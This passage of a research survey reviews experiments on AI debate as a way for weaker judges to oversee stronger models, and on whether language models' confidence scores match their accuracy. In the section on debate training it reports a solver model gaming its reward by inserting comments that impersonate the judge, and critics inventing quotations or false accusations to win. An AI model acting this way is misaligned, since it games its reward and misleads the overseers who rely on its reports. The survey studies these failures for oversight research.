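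Bertalanič and Fortuna hypothesize that frontier models conform as well, because developers also train them on human approval. Their own reasoning experiment gives some reason to doubt that the losses would be as large as in small models. The possible gains may also be smaller. In the MMLU test, a single agent was already right 85% of the time, so debate could correct at most the remaining 15%, and only where someone in the group found the error. The single agent used about 1,500 tokens per answer, while the debate used about 21,500 and scored 5 points higher. Whether that gain justifies the extra tokens depends on how serious a wrong answer would be and on whether a larger vote with the same token budget would have done as well.

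## Experiments with a judge who reads opposing arguments

Agents in a multi-agent debate can persuade one another to abandon a correct answer. Judged debate avoids this because each debater defends its own answer throughout. Experiments on this method measure how often the judge picks the correct answer, but not how often models would find it themselves, because the researchers usually supply it as one of the two options.

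### The shared design

Most of these experiments use questions with one right and one wrong answer, and the researchers give each of two copies of a strong model a different answer to defend. The debate usually lasts three rounds, and the judge is a person or a weaker model.

Researchers compare the judge's accuracy with two baselines. In one, the judge answers without help. In the other, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is right half the time.

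Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because the adviser has to defend the wrong answer in half of the cases. A judge who always believes the adviser will therefore be right 50% of the time, however much the adviser knows. In ordinary use, a model would argue for the answer it considers right, and believing it would work much better. The judge without help is a stronger baseline, and debate beats it less reliably.

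### A text that the judge cannot see

The best-known positive results come from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debaters, copies of GPT-4 Turbo, argued over questions about science-fiction stories several thousand words long, which they could read and the judge could not. They could quote from the story, and software marked every quotation that matched the text. Khan and colleagues told the judge to trust only marked quotations.

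| Judge | Alone | One adviser | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |

The last human figure is an estimate based on earlier readers of the same stories. The others come from a test phase in which 21 trained judges made 953 judgments. Letting the judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. More confident judgments were more often right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the judgments with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and 94% of the answers were right.

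Debate raised the model judge's accuracy by 28 points, but giving the same judge the story would have added another 17. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested judges on three sets of questions about articles hidden from the judge. Debate made every judge except the weakest model more accurate than it was unaided, and every judge did best when given the article. In these tests, debate works partly by finding the relevant passages for the judge.

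### Quotations and long arguments

Suppose the question is why a captain abandoned his ship. One debater argues that the reactor was failing, and the other that the crew mutinied. The first can quote the captain's order to evacuate before the reactor explodes. The judge can understand this sentence without any special ability, and the software guarantees that it is in the story. The second can quote an ambiguous remark about an angry crew but cannot invent a mutiny scene. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this check of quotations. Without it, a debater could make up a different story, and the judge could not find out.

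No such check exists when the judge has all the information but is worse at reasoning. In a mathematical argument, the judge may have to follow every step to find the one that fails, and a debater can make an argument so complicated that neither side can find the error. Without help, a judge who has not read a story has to guess, so almost any true information helps, but a judge who can see the whole problem may already be right 85% of the time. A persuasive wrong argument can then lower the judge's accuracy more than a good argument raises it.

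Kenton and colleagues tested this difference with nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the debaters, and four models served as judges. Five of the sets, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, hid nothing from the judge. On these, debate still beat consultancy, but the comparison with the unaided judge was mixed:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate than alone.
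- GPT-3.5 did better with debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, did worse with debate.

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most relevant, since Gemma may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro gets no new information from debaters that are copies of it. They conclude that debate has a small advantage or none with these two judges. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

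Very weak judges may need a less combative format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, it did 6.3% better than debate on average for the weakest judges, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger groups. The suggested reason is that stronger judges can get useful information from the conflict.

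### People who already have an opinion

Human judges usually already have a view on a question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. They gave answers before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single adviser over three rounds. The models had reference sources to cite.

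| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before one adviser | After one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

A second look at the question could explain some of the improvement after debate, but people in the consultancy condition, who had one adviser, also got a second look and did not improve overall. For the sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant.

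Judges with one adviser were poor at separating good advice from bad. They switched answers 75% of the time when the adviser correctly contradicted their first answer, but also 51% of the time when their first answer was correct and the adviser contradicted it. Debate also improved calibration, with a Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy. Stating 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, so even after a debate the judges' confidence was only slightly better than that.

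In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than GPT-4o, and ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. About half of the judges started with a false general belief that could lead to more specific errors. For example, a person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to believe that American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. The debaters knew far more about the subjects than the judges did, but they had no text that was hidden from the judges. No software verified the debaters' claims.

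Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The gain from debate is statistically significant but probably overstates the effect. The percentages match a group of 92 people who happened to start well below 50% on a two-option question, so their accuracy would probably have risen even if they had just guessed again. Two other groups that also read debates before discussing them rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Averaging the three groups gives a more cautious estimate, a rise from about 48% to 58%.

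These judges scored far below the 88% that people reached with verified quotations. The questions, debaters and judges all differed, so the gap could have more than one cause, but it fits the view that debate works best when the judge can check the evidence.

Carro and colleagues also tried combining several judges. With a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When people discussed the debate with one another, accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. As in the experiments with debating models, groups got most of their benefit without discussion.

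### Model judges

Replacing human judges with models would make judged debate much cheaper. In the COVID-19 experiment, default GPT-4o judges were right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as people. GPT-4o judges told to play a person with a specified background and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew that background and those beliefs. Rahman and colleagues see this result as a sign that models could supervise other models.

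The newer results are less encouraging. Carro and colleagues asked several models the same questions before and after debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

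Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these models already answered most of the questions correctly, so a debate could add little. Gemma had more room to improve but ended with accuracy no better than guessing, so a large gap in ability does not guarantee that the weaker model will benefit.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to hold false beliefs. Under this instruction, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These judges may have been following their instructions when they answered wrongly, so the figures are weak evidence about how a model would respond if it were really mistaken.

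When panels of three Claude judges discussed their verdicts, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up right answers 18.7% of the time and corrected wrong ones 25.8% of the time. The difference in correction rates was clearer with seven judges, where discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.

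### Persuasion and truth

If models get better at persuading, judged debate could become less reliable, depending on which side improves more. If both improve equally, the judge's accuracy should stay the same.

Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, which chess players use. A debater with a lead of x points wins with a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

The experiment used 20 debaters built from four models. To make some debaters more persuasive, the software generated up to 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model, which wasn't told the right answer, rated most convincing. Each debater had one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The rating for right answers was higher, and the gap grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy equals the right side's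 chance of winning, so a 200-point gap between the two ratings corresponds to 76% accuracy.

With a single adviser, more persuasion made the judge less accurate. Part of this follows from the design, since a judge who always believes the adviser is right exactly 50% of the time. But selecting arguments also helped advisers defending wrong answers relatively more than those defending right ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports a similar contrast. Its human debaters were more skilled than its AI debaters, and judges did better with the humans in debate but worse with them in consultancy.

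The effect is weaker on other questions. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debaters also did better when arguing for the right answer, but this advantage was not clearly larger for more persuasive debaters. On questions without a hidden text, the choice of debater made little difference to the judge's accuracy.

The honest side may also owe some of its lead to developers training commercial models to be truthful. Such a model may defend a wrong answer badly because it has had little practice. Khan and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for deceptive models. They most often attributed human judges' mistakes to poor arguing by the debater with the right answer, usually because it chose weak quotations, so better debaters might still improve the results.

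### Training debaters to win

Choosing the best of 16 arguments is a mild form of optimisation, whereas training changes the model and gives it many more chances to find arguments that mislead the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports on models trained by debating themselves about long texts. Model judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. Training single advisers to persuade produced no such improvement.

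A harder test came in August 2026 from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model learns from the scores that another model gives it. Reward hacking means earning high scores through the judge's mistakes instead of good work. The training used competition mathematics and hid nothing from the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played two roles:

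1. As the solver, it wrote a solution and a final answer.
2. As the critic, it read the solution and wrote an objection of limited length.
3. The judge read both and decided eight times whether the answer was right. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The solver chose its own answer, and the critic was always rewarded for defeating it. A comparison version trained the solver without a critic.

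Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, these tricks did not come to dominate, and accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Peak accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the true answers as rewards reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. In practice, the stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

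This success depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage, although the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

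The solver could still improve against a dishonest critic, because a correct and complete solution was harder to attack than a wrong one and so getting the mathematics right was rewarded despite bad objections. The judge was a greater obstacle than the critic. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critic learned to do this only slowly, although it could learn to classify solutions accurately.

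Kenton and colleagues also describe two related experiments from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that debate training made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic helped, but optimising it to win added little. More persuasive critics are therefore not reliably more truthful, even when having a critic improves the solver's answers.

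### Models that choose their own answers

When debaters are assigned sides, one of them always defends the right answer. Outside an experiment, two copies of a model may share a misconception and have nothing to debate. Even if one has to oppose the other, it may not know which alternative is right.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that debaters are more persuasive when they agree with their assigned side. If models know most of the answers in an experiment, this advantage will usually favour the correct answer. But it should favour the wrong answer on questions where the models are mistaken, which is where supervision matters most.

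To come closer to real use, the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues examined cases where a debater's assigned answer matched the one the model would have given alone. On questions without a hidden text or images, this answer was right 84% of the time. A single adviser defending this answer convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

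Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge with one adviser accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 20% of wrong ones, while a judge who reads a debate accepts 85% and rejects 45%. If the model is right half of the time, as assigning sides ensures, the judge is correct 65% of the time with debate and 57.5% with one adviser. If the model is right 84% of the time, the judge is correct 78.6% of the time with debate and 83% with one adviser. Debate could still be preferable for training in the second case, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

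In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did not assign sides. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree. The judge saw the whole problem and labelled the solution right or wrong. In the baseline, an adviser defended its own solution without a critic, so it never had to argue for something it had rejected.

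Debate helped in three of five pairings of debaters and judges. The judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong solutions, rose by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged, and by 14.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The third pairing, from the Qwen family, gained 14.0 points with one prompt and 7.3 with another. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second adviser did not produce the same improvement, so the extra computation does not explain the gain.

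Two conditions separated these pairings from the two that gained nothing. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The judge from OpenAI's gpt-oss family failed the second condition. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but both conditions are easy to test before using debate on a new task.

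A full debate with rebuttals gave the judge no measurable gain over the critic's first statement alone. In the three successful pairings, the judge's accuracy ended within 3 points of the critic's own, so a user who trusted the critic could have taken its verdict directly. The judge matters when the critic may be trying to mislead, as the trained critics did.

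## Measurements of whether confidence matches accuracy

A confidence-weighted vote depends on how well its confidence scores match accuracy, which researchers can test without running a vote. They collect a model's answers with a confidence score for each, mark the answers right or wrong, and compare the scores with the marks. This measures how well confidence tracked accuracy for that model, on those questions, with that way of asking. The results may not carry over to easier or harder questions, and they do not show whether a group of models would choose better answers by using the scores.

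### How training changes confidence

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, summarise the early research on calibration. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that token probabilities matched accuracy fairly well in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text. Later work found that calibration got worse after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that models' stated confidence matched accuracy better than token probabilities did on factual questions. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues compared ways of asking models for their confidence and found modest gains, but the models remained overconfident.

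There is a plausible reason for the loss of calibration. When a model is trained to predict text, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match how often each token follows, so this training favours calibration.

Training that rewards good answers has a different effect. It pushes the probability of the likelier answer towards 100%, even when that answer is right less often. Suppose one answer is right 70% of the time and the only alternative 30%, and the model earns one point when it is right. If it gives the two answers in those proportions, it averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points. If it always gives the likelier answer, it averages 0.70.

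*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Their scores usually ranked right answers above wrong ones, but calibration error was high because the probabilities were too concentrated on one answer. If a model exaggerates the odds by squaring them, for example, confidences of 60%, 70% and 80% become 69%, 84% and 94%. The order stays the same, and a researcher can correct the confidences with a single factor like the one Elahi and colleagues used, provided that the exaggeration is equally strong on every kind of question.

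### Three kinds of score on the same questions

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of calculating confidence. On factual questions with one right answer, Llama 3.1 70B was right 48.0% of the time. Its average confidence was 51.3% when measured by agreement among samples (about 3 points too high), 77.6% by token probabilities (about 30 points too high) and 94.8% when the model stated its own confidence (about 47 points too high). Each gap is a lower limit on the expected calibration error, because overconfidence on some answers and underconfidence on others can cancel out in an average.

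A model's stated confidence depends heavily on how the researcher asks for it. It fell from 94.8% to 81.9% when the prompt asked for several candidate answers with a confidence for each, and to 63.6% when a second query asked the model to rate an answer it had already given. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that stated confidence reflects both whether a model has information about its own uncertainty and whether it can put that information accurately into words.

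Token probabilities may also depend on the wording around the answer, so Kim and Kang scored the same answers after different lead-ins, such as "Answer:" and "Guess:", and checked whether this changed which of the two signals was better.

It is less clear which source of confidence best separates right answers from wrong ones. In the tests by Wang, Ni and colleagues, token probabilities and agreement usually ranked right answers above wrong ones better than a second query did, while confidence stated along with the answer did poorly. Elahi and colleagues found a very small difference in the other direction after averaging three confidence statements per answer and correcting both stated confidence and token probabilities for general overconfidence. Stated confidence had a lower (better) Brier score on all five of their question sets, but only by 0.003 to 0.005. On three of the five sets,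 both Brier scores were above 0.23, little better than the 0.25 for constant 50% confidence.

### Frontier models in 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models to state their confidence on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options. A quarter of the questions were about physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter were calculations, and a third group asked for a specific word from a well-known book. The last group was meant to be unknowable, for example the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

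Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. Nearly all of its confidence scores were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

The Brier score improves when a model gets more questions right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of the questions. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by 28%. The human comparison was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105. Constant confidence would have given the volunteer 0.208, so varying it cut their score nearly in half. By this measure, the volunteer was considerably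 better than Gemini at telling right answers from wrong ones, although their Brier scores were almost equal.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models and more reasoning generally improve calibration. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 with the most reasoning. Since larger models and longer reasoning also tend to produce more right answers, the Brier score alone cannot show how much of the improvement is due to better confidence.

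The results look very different on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions that the organisers chose to be hard for leading models. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* gives these figures from Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, as of February 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points |
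| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 points |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77 points |

The more accurate models in the table have smaller calibration errors, probably in large part because they get more questions right while their confidence stays about as high. A model's average confidence is at most its accuracy plus its calibration error, and is close to that sum if the model is overconfident throughout. This sum is between 80% and 96% for these models, and is highest for the most accurate one.

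Errors in the answer key may explain part of the gap. A July 2025 investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the correct answer where the key is wrong is marked as overconfident.

These models are no longer the newest. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists accuracies of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. If a model with 55.5% accuracy were still 85% confident on average, its calibration error would be at least 29.5 points.

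### Rewarding accurate confidence

If ordinary rewards damage calibration, a developer can include confidence in the reward. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the model's stated confidence. A simple reward is

z − (c − z)²

The first part of the reward is for accuracy, and the second subtracts the squared error that the Brier score measures. Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. The average reward is 0.49 if the model states 70% confidence and 0.43 if it states 95%. A reward for accuracy alone would average 0.70 in both cases, so it would not favor stating 70%.

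The first part is also necessary because, with the penalty alone, the model could earn the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

This reward also favours discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 50% of the time on the rest. If it stated 70% confidence on every question, it would be perfectly calibrated, with an average penalty of 0.21. Stating 90% on the first half and 50% on the second would lower the average penalty to 0.17.

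*CALIBER* (2026) studies confidence statements placed before and after a model's reasoning. An early statement could help a system decide whether a question needs more samples or a second model, while a later one can reflect how the reasoning went. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) instead trains a separate "companion" to estimate confidence. It notes that these methods are difficult to compare because models that state their own confidence sometimes fail to produce a valid number. It leaves those responses out of its confidence measures but includes them in its accuracy figures.

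Trained confidence can be well calibrated on questions that resemble the training examples. But according to Wang, Ni and colleagues, it requires many labelled examples and often generalises poorly to other kinds of question. This seriously limits its use in an ensemble that has to answer questions from many fields.

### Questions with several right answers

Agreement among samples was the best-calibrated of the three sources on questions with one right answer, but it can fail on questions with several right answers. Suppose a model answers "What is an over-the-counter drug I can take for a headache?" twenty times, giving ibuprofen twelve times, acetaminophen six times and a wrong answer twice. Eighteen of the answers are right, but the agreement score is only 60% for ibuprofen and 30% for acetaminophen.

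To measure the effect, Wang, Ni and colleagues wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. Many questions differed only in details such as the range of years in "Name one person who received this award between these years". The results for Llama 3.1 70B were:

| | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
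| Token probabilities | 77.6% | 76.4% | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

As the number of right answers per question increased, the questions became easier but the model's confidence fell. The agreement score went from 3 points too high to 26 points too low. The other two scores started much too high, so their average gap from accuracy shrank, from 30 to 9 points for token probabilities and from 47 to 31 points for stated confidence.

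When all four kinds of question are mixed, those with more right answers tend to get lower confidence scores, even though the model is more likely to be right on them. As the mixture became more varied, most methods therefore had a lower AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Agreement fell more in larger models. Between questions with one right answer and those with six, it fell by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang, Ni and colleagues think this is because larger models know more of the right answers and alternate among them.

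The proposed remedy is to add up the token probabilities of the different answers in the sample. In the headache example, a model that gives ibuprofen a probability of 60% and acetaminophen 30% would get a combined confidence of 90%. When a model lacks the answer, it spreads its probability over many unlikely ones, so the answers in a limited sample add up to much less. This method performed best on mixed questions and still did well on those with one right answer.

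But the sum doesn't distinguish between two correct answers and two conflicting answers of which at most one is correct. It can indicate that a model probably has some relevant information about the question, which makes it more useful for deciding whether to ask another model than for choosing between two answers.

### Agreement among different models

An agreement score for a group of models requires no extra sampling, because each model has already answered the question. *MOSAIC* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this score to save computation. Its system chooses three models for each question from a pool of six, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Another model normally reads the three responses and writes the final answer, but the system can skip this step when all three agree.

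The three models agreed on 960 of 2,100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and their shared answer was right on 82.9% of them. On the other 1,140 questions, the published figures imply that the full system was right about 47% of the time. Used as a two-valued confidence score, unanimity has an AUROC of about 0.69 for distinguishing the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

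Skipping the last step on the unanimous questions did not reduce accuracy, because the shared answer was right slightly more often than the final model's answer would have been (82.4%). The results were similar on two other benchmarks, where the three models agreed on 47% of medical exam questions and 37% of graduate-level science questions.

Unanimity is overconfident if read as a probability, though, since unanimous answers were right 83% of the time rather than 100%. All three models gave the same wrong answer on about 164 questions. If each model were right 60% of the time, and their errors were independent and spread evenly over nine wrong options, this would happen on fewer than two questions.

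Long answers were also a sign of difficulty, averaging 2,696 tokens when all three models disagreed and 1,064 when they were unanimous. When two of the three agreed, their shared answer was less reliable if one was much less certain than the other, as measured by the entropy of their token probabilities. A weighting rule could account for this difference in certainty, which a simple vote count ignores.

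### Confidence during a debate

A model should become less confident after reading good objections. Prasad and Nguyen tested whether this happens with ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in 60 debates on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one it privately bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. Only one side can win a debate, so calibrated bets would average 50 across the two sides.

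| Debate | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies that can see each other's bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Copies told that the odds are even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with at least 75% confidence. Opening confidence was already too high before either side had read the other's case, and it rose during the debate.

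Debates between copies of the same model make overconfidence easier to identify than debates between different models. When two different models debate, the stronger one could reasonably bet 73%, so only the average over both sides proves overconfidence. A copy is as able as its opponent, so even a single opening bet can be compared with 50%, unless one side of the motion is easier to argue. If one copy then argues better, it may have good reason to raise its bet, but its opponent should lower its own by about as much, so the average should not rise.

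Telling the models the odds mostly removed their overconfidence at the start of the debates. Their opening bets averaged exactly 50.0%, but the average was 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 57% for GPT-4o mini, while o3-mini bet 50% every time. The average bet still rose by 7 points during the debates, although no debate ended with both sides betting above 75%.

However, confidence in winning a debate differs from confidence in a fact. The motions had no correct answer, and each model had to defend an assigned side, so a high bet may partly reflect its role as an advocate. Unlike opposing debaters, who cannot both win, two models that agree about a fact can both be right. If each is 70% confident and learns that the other independently reached the same answer, both should become more confident. Researchers studying discussions of facts therefore have to compare the change in confidence with the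 change in accuracy.

#### Discussions with a correct answer

Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues reported in *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (2024) that discussion improves calibration. Several agents first answer the question, some using search or programming tools. Six GPT-3.5 agents then each argue for one of the proposed answers, and other agents rate the arguments and check their factual claims. Each of the six reads one argument for its answer and one against, votes again and states a new confidence. The system averages these scores. Unlike the policy debaters, these agents can change sides, and they get feedback on the facts.

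Compared with a baseline that combined stated confidence with agreement over six samples, discussion lowered the expected calibration error on five of six question sets, for example from 9.2 to 5.5 points on questions about dates. But the Brier score was worse on four of the six, rising, for example, from 0.094 to 0.129 on science questions. When calibration improves and the Brier score gets worse, either the model gave fewer right answers or its confidence distinguished less well between right and wrong ones. The tools may explain some of the improvement in calibration, so it is unclear how much the discussion contributed.

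Accuracy rose together with confidence in a newer experiment, reported in *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026). Two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters answered 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered first, and the other could agree or object. If it objected, they exchanged up to two more responses. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

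The models' initial confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, and it never fell below 60%. A model that successfully defended its answer did not become less confident, and one that changed its answer often became more confident. Some of this increase was justified, since the final answers were more accurate. In 577 cases, debate corrected a wrong first answer given with over 90% confidence. A system that held debates only when the first model stated low confidence would have missed those errors.

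Vamosi and Forkert's prompt instructed the first model to be confident, because in early trials the models doubted themselves and took too long. They did not test a version without this instruction, so we can infer little from their results about the models' usual confidence. They also found that models were more likely to give way to a more confident opponent. If models are equally confident in right and wrong answers, that tendency does not help them find the right one.

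Elahi and colleagues ranked each system's answers by confidence, kept only the most confident ones, and averaged the accuracy over every possible cut-off. When answers were ranked by stated confidence, one round of ordinary debate lowered this average on four of five question sets and raised it by 8.4 points on the fifth, MMLU.

Debate also changed the accuracy of the answers, which explains part of these effects. On HatEval, a set of questions about hate speech, the measure fell by 8.4 points with stated confidence but rose by 0.9 with token probabilities for answers from the same debates. On this set, debate seems to have harmed the models' stated confidence more than their token probabilities. When the models debated only the questions they had disagreed on, the measure improved on all five sets with both kinds of score.

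### What a weighted vote needs

In a confidence-weighted vote among different models, a given score needs to mean about the same accuracy for each model. Otherwise, one overconfident model can outvote several accurate ones. Current models do not meet this condition without correction. On questions from ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident in two.

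Developers can calibrate each model separately on labelled questions, but the correction may not carry over to other questions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was underconfident on ConfidenceBench, but on Humanity's Last Exam it had an accuracy of 34% and a calibration error of 46 points, which is possible only if it was overconfident on many of those questions. Raising its confidence scores to correct for the first test would worsen its calibration on the second.

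Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores cannot show which of two disagreeing models is right if the scores reflect only how hard the question is. Suppose two models are each right on 95% of 100 easy questions and 40% of 100 hard ones, and state exactly those confidences. Each has an AUROC of 0.81, but both give the same confidence on any single question.

Token probabilities can separate a question's answer options less clearly when there are more of them. In *Self-Ensemble*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the same science questions with two, four, six or eight options. As the number of options grew, the models became less confident when they were right and more confident when they were wrong. Average accuracy fell from 89.9% to 66.8%, partly because there were more ways to be wrong. For example, Llama 3 8B correctly answered that a vehicle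 causes air pollution when it had four options, but with eight it chose "negative feedback", which had also been on the shorter list.

Xu and colleagues therefore divided the eight options at random into two groups of four, had the model score each group separately, and averaged each option's probability over 20 such divisions. A wrong option can score highly in a group without the right answer, but on average the two share a group in three out of seven divisions. The method needed no labelled examples and raised Llama's accuracy on the eight-option questions from 73.2% to 80.7%.

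Computed over a whole benchmark, calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC cannot show whether confidence scores separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A more direct test for an ensemble is to take only the questions on which its models disagree and at least one is right, and count how often the most confident model is right.

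## Tests of whether model critiques are right

Unlike a confidence score, which applies to a whole answer, a critique names a particular fault, so researchers can check whether that fault exists. They give the critic, a model that reviews answers, material with known errors and compare its objections with those errors. This measures how accurate the critiques are on that material, but not whether a model that reads them will revise its answer well.

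### Caught, missed and invented errors

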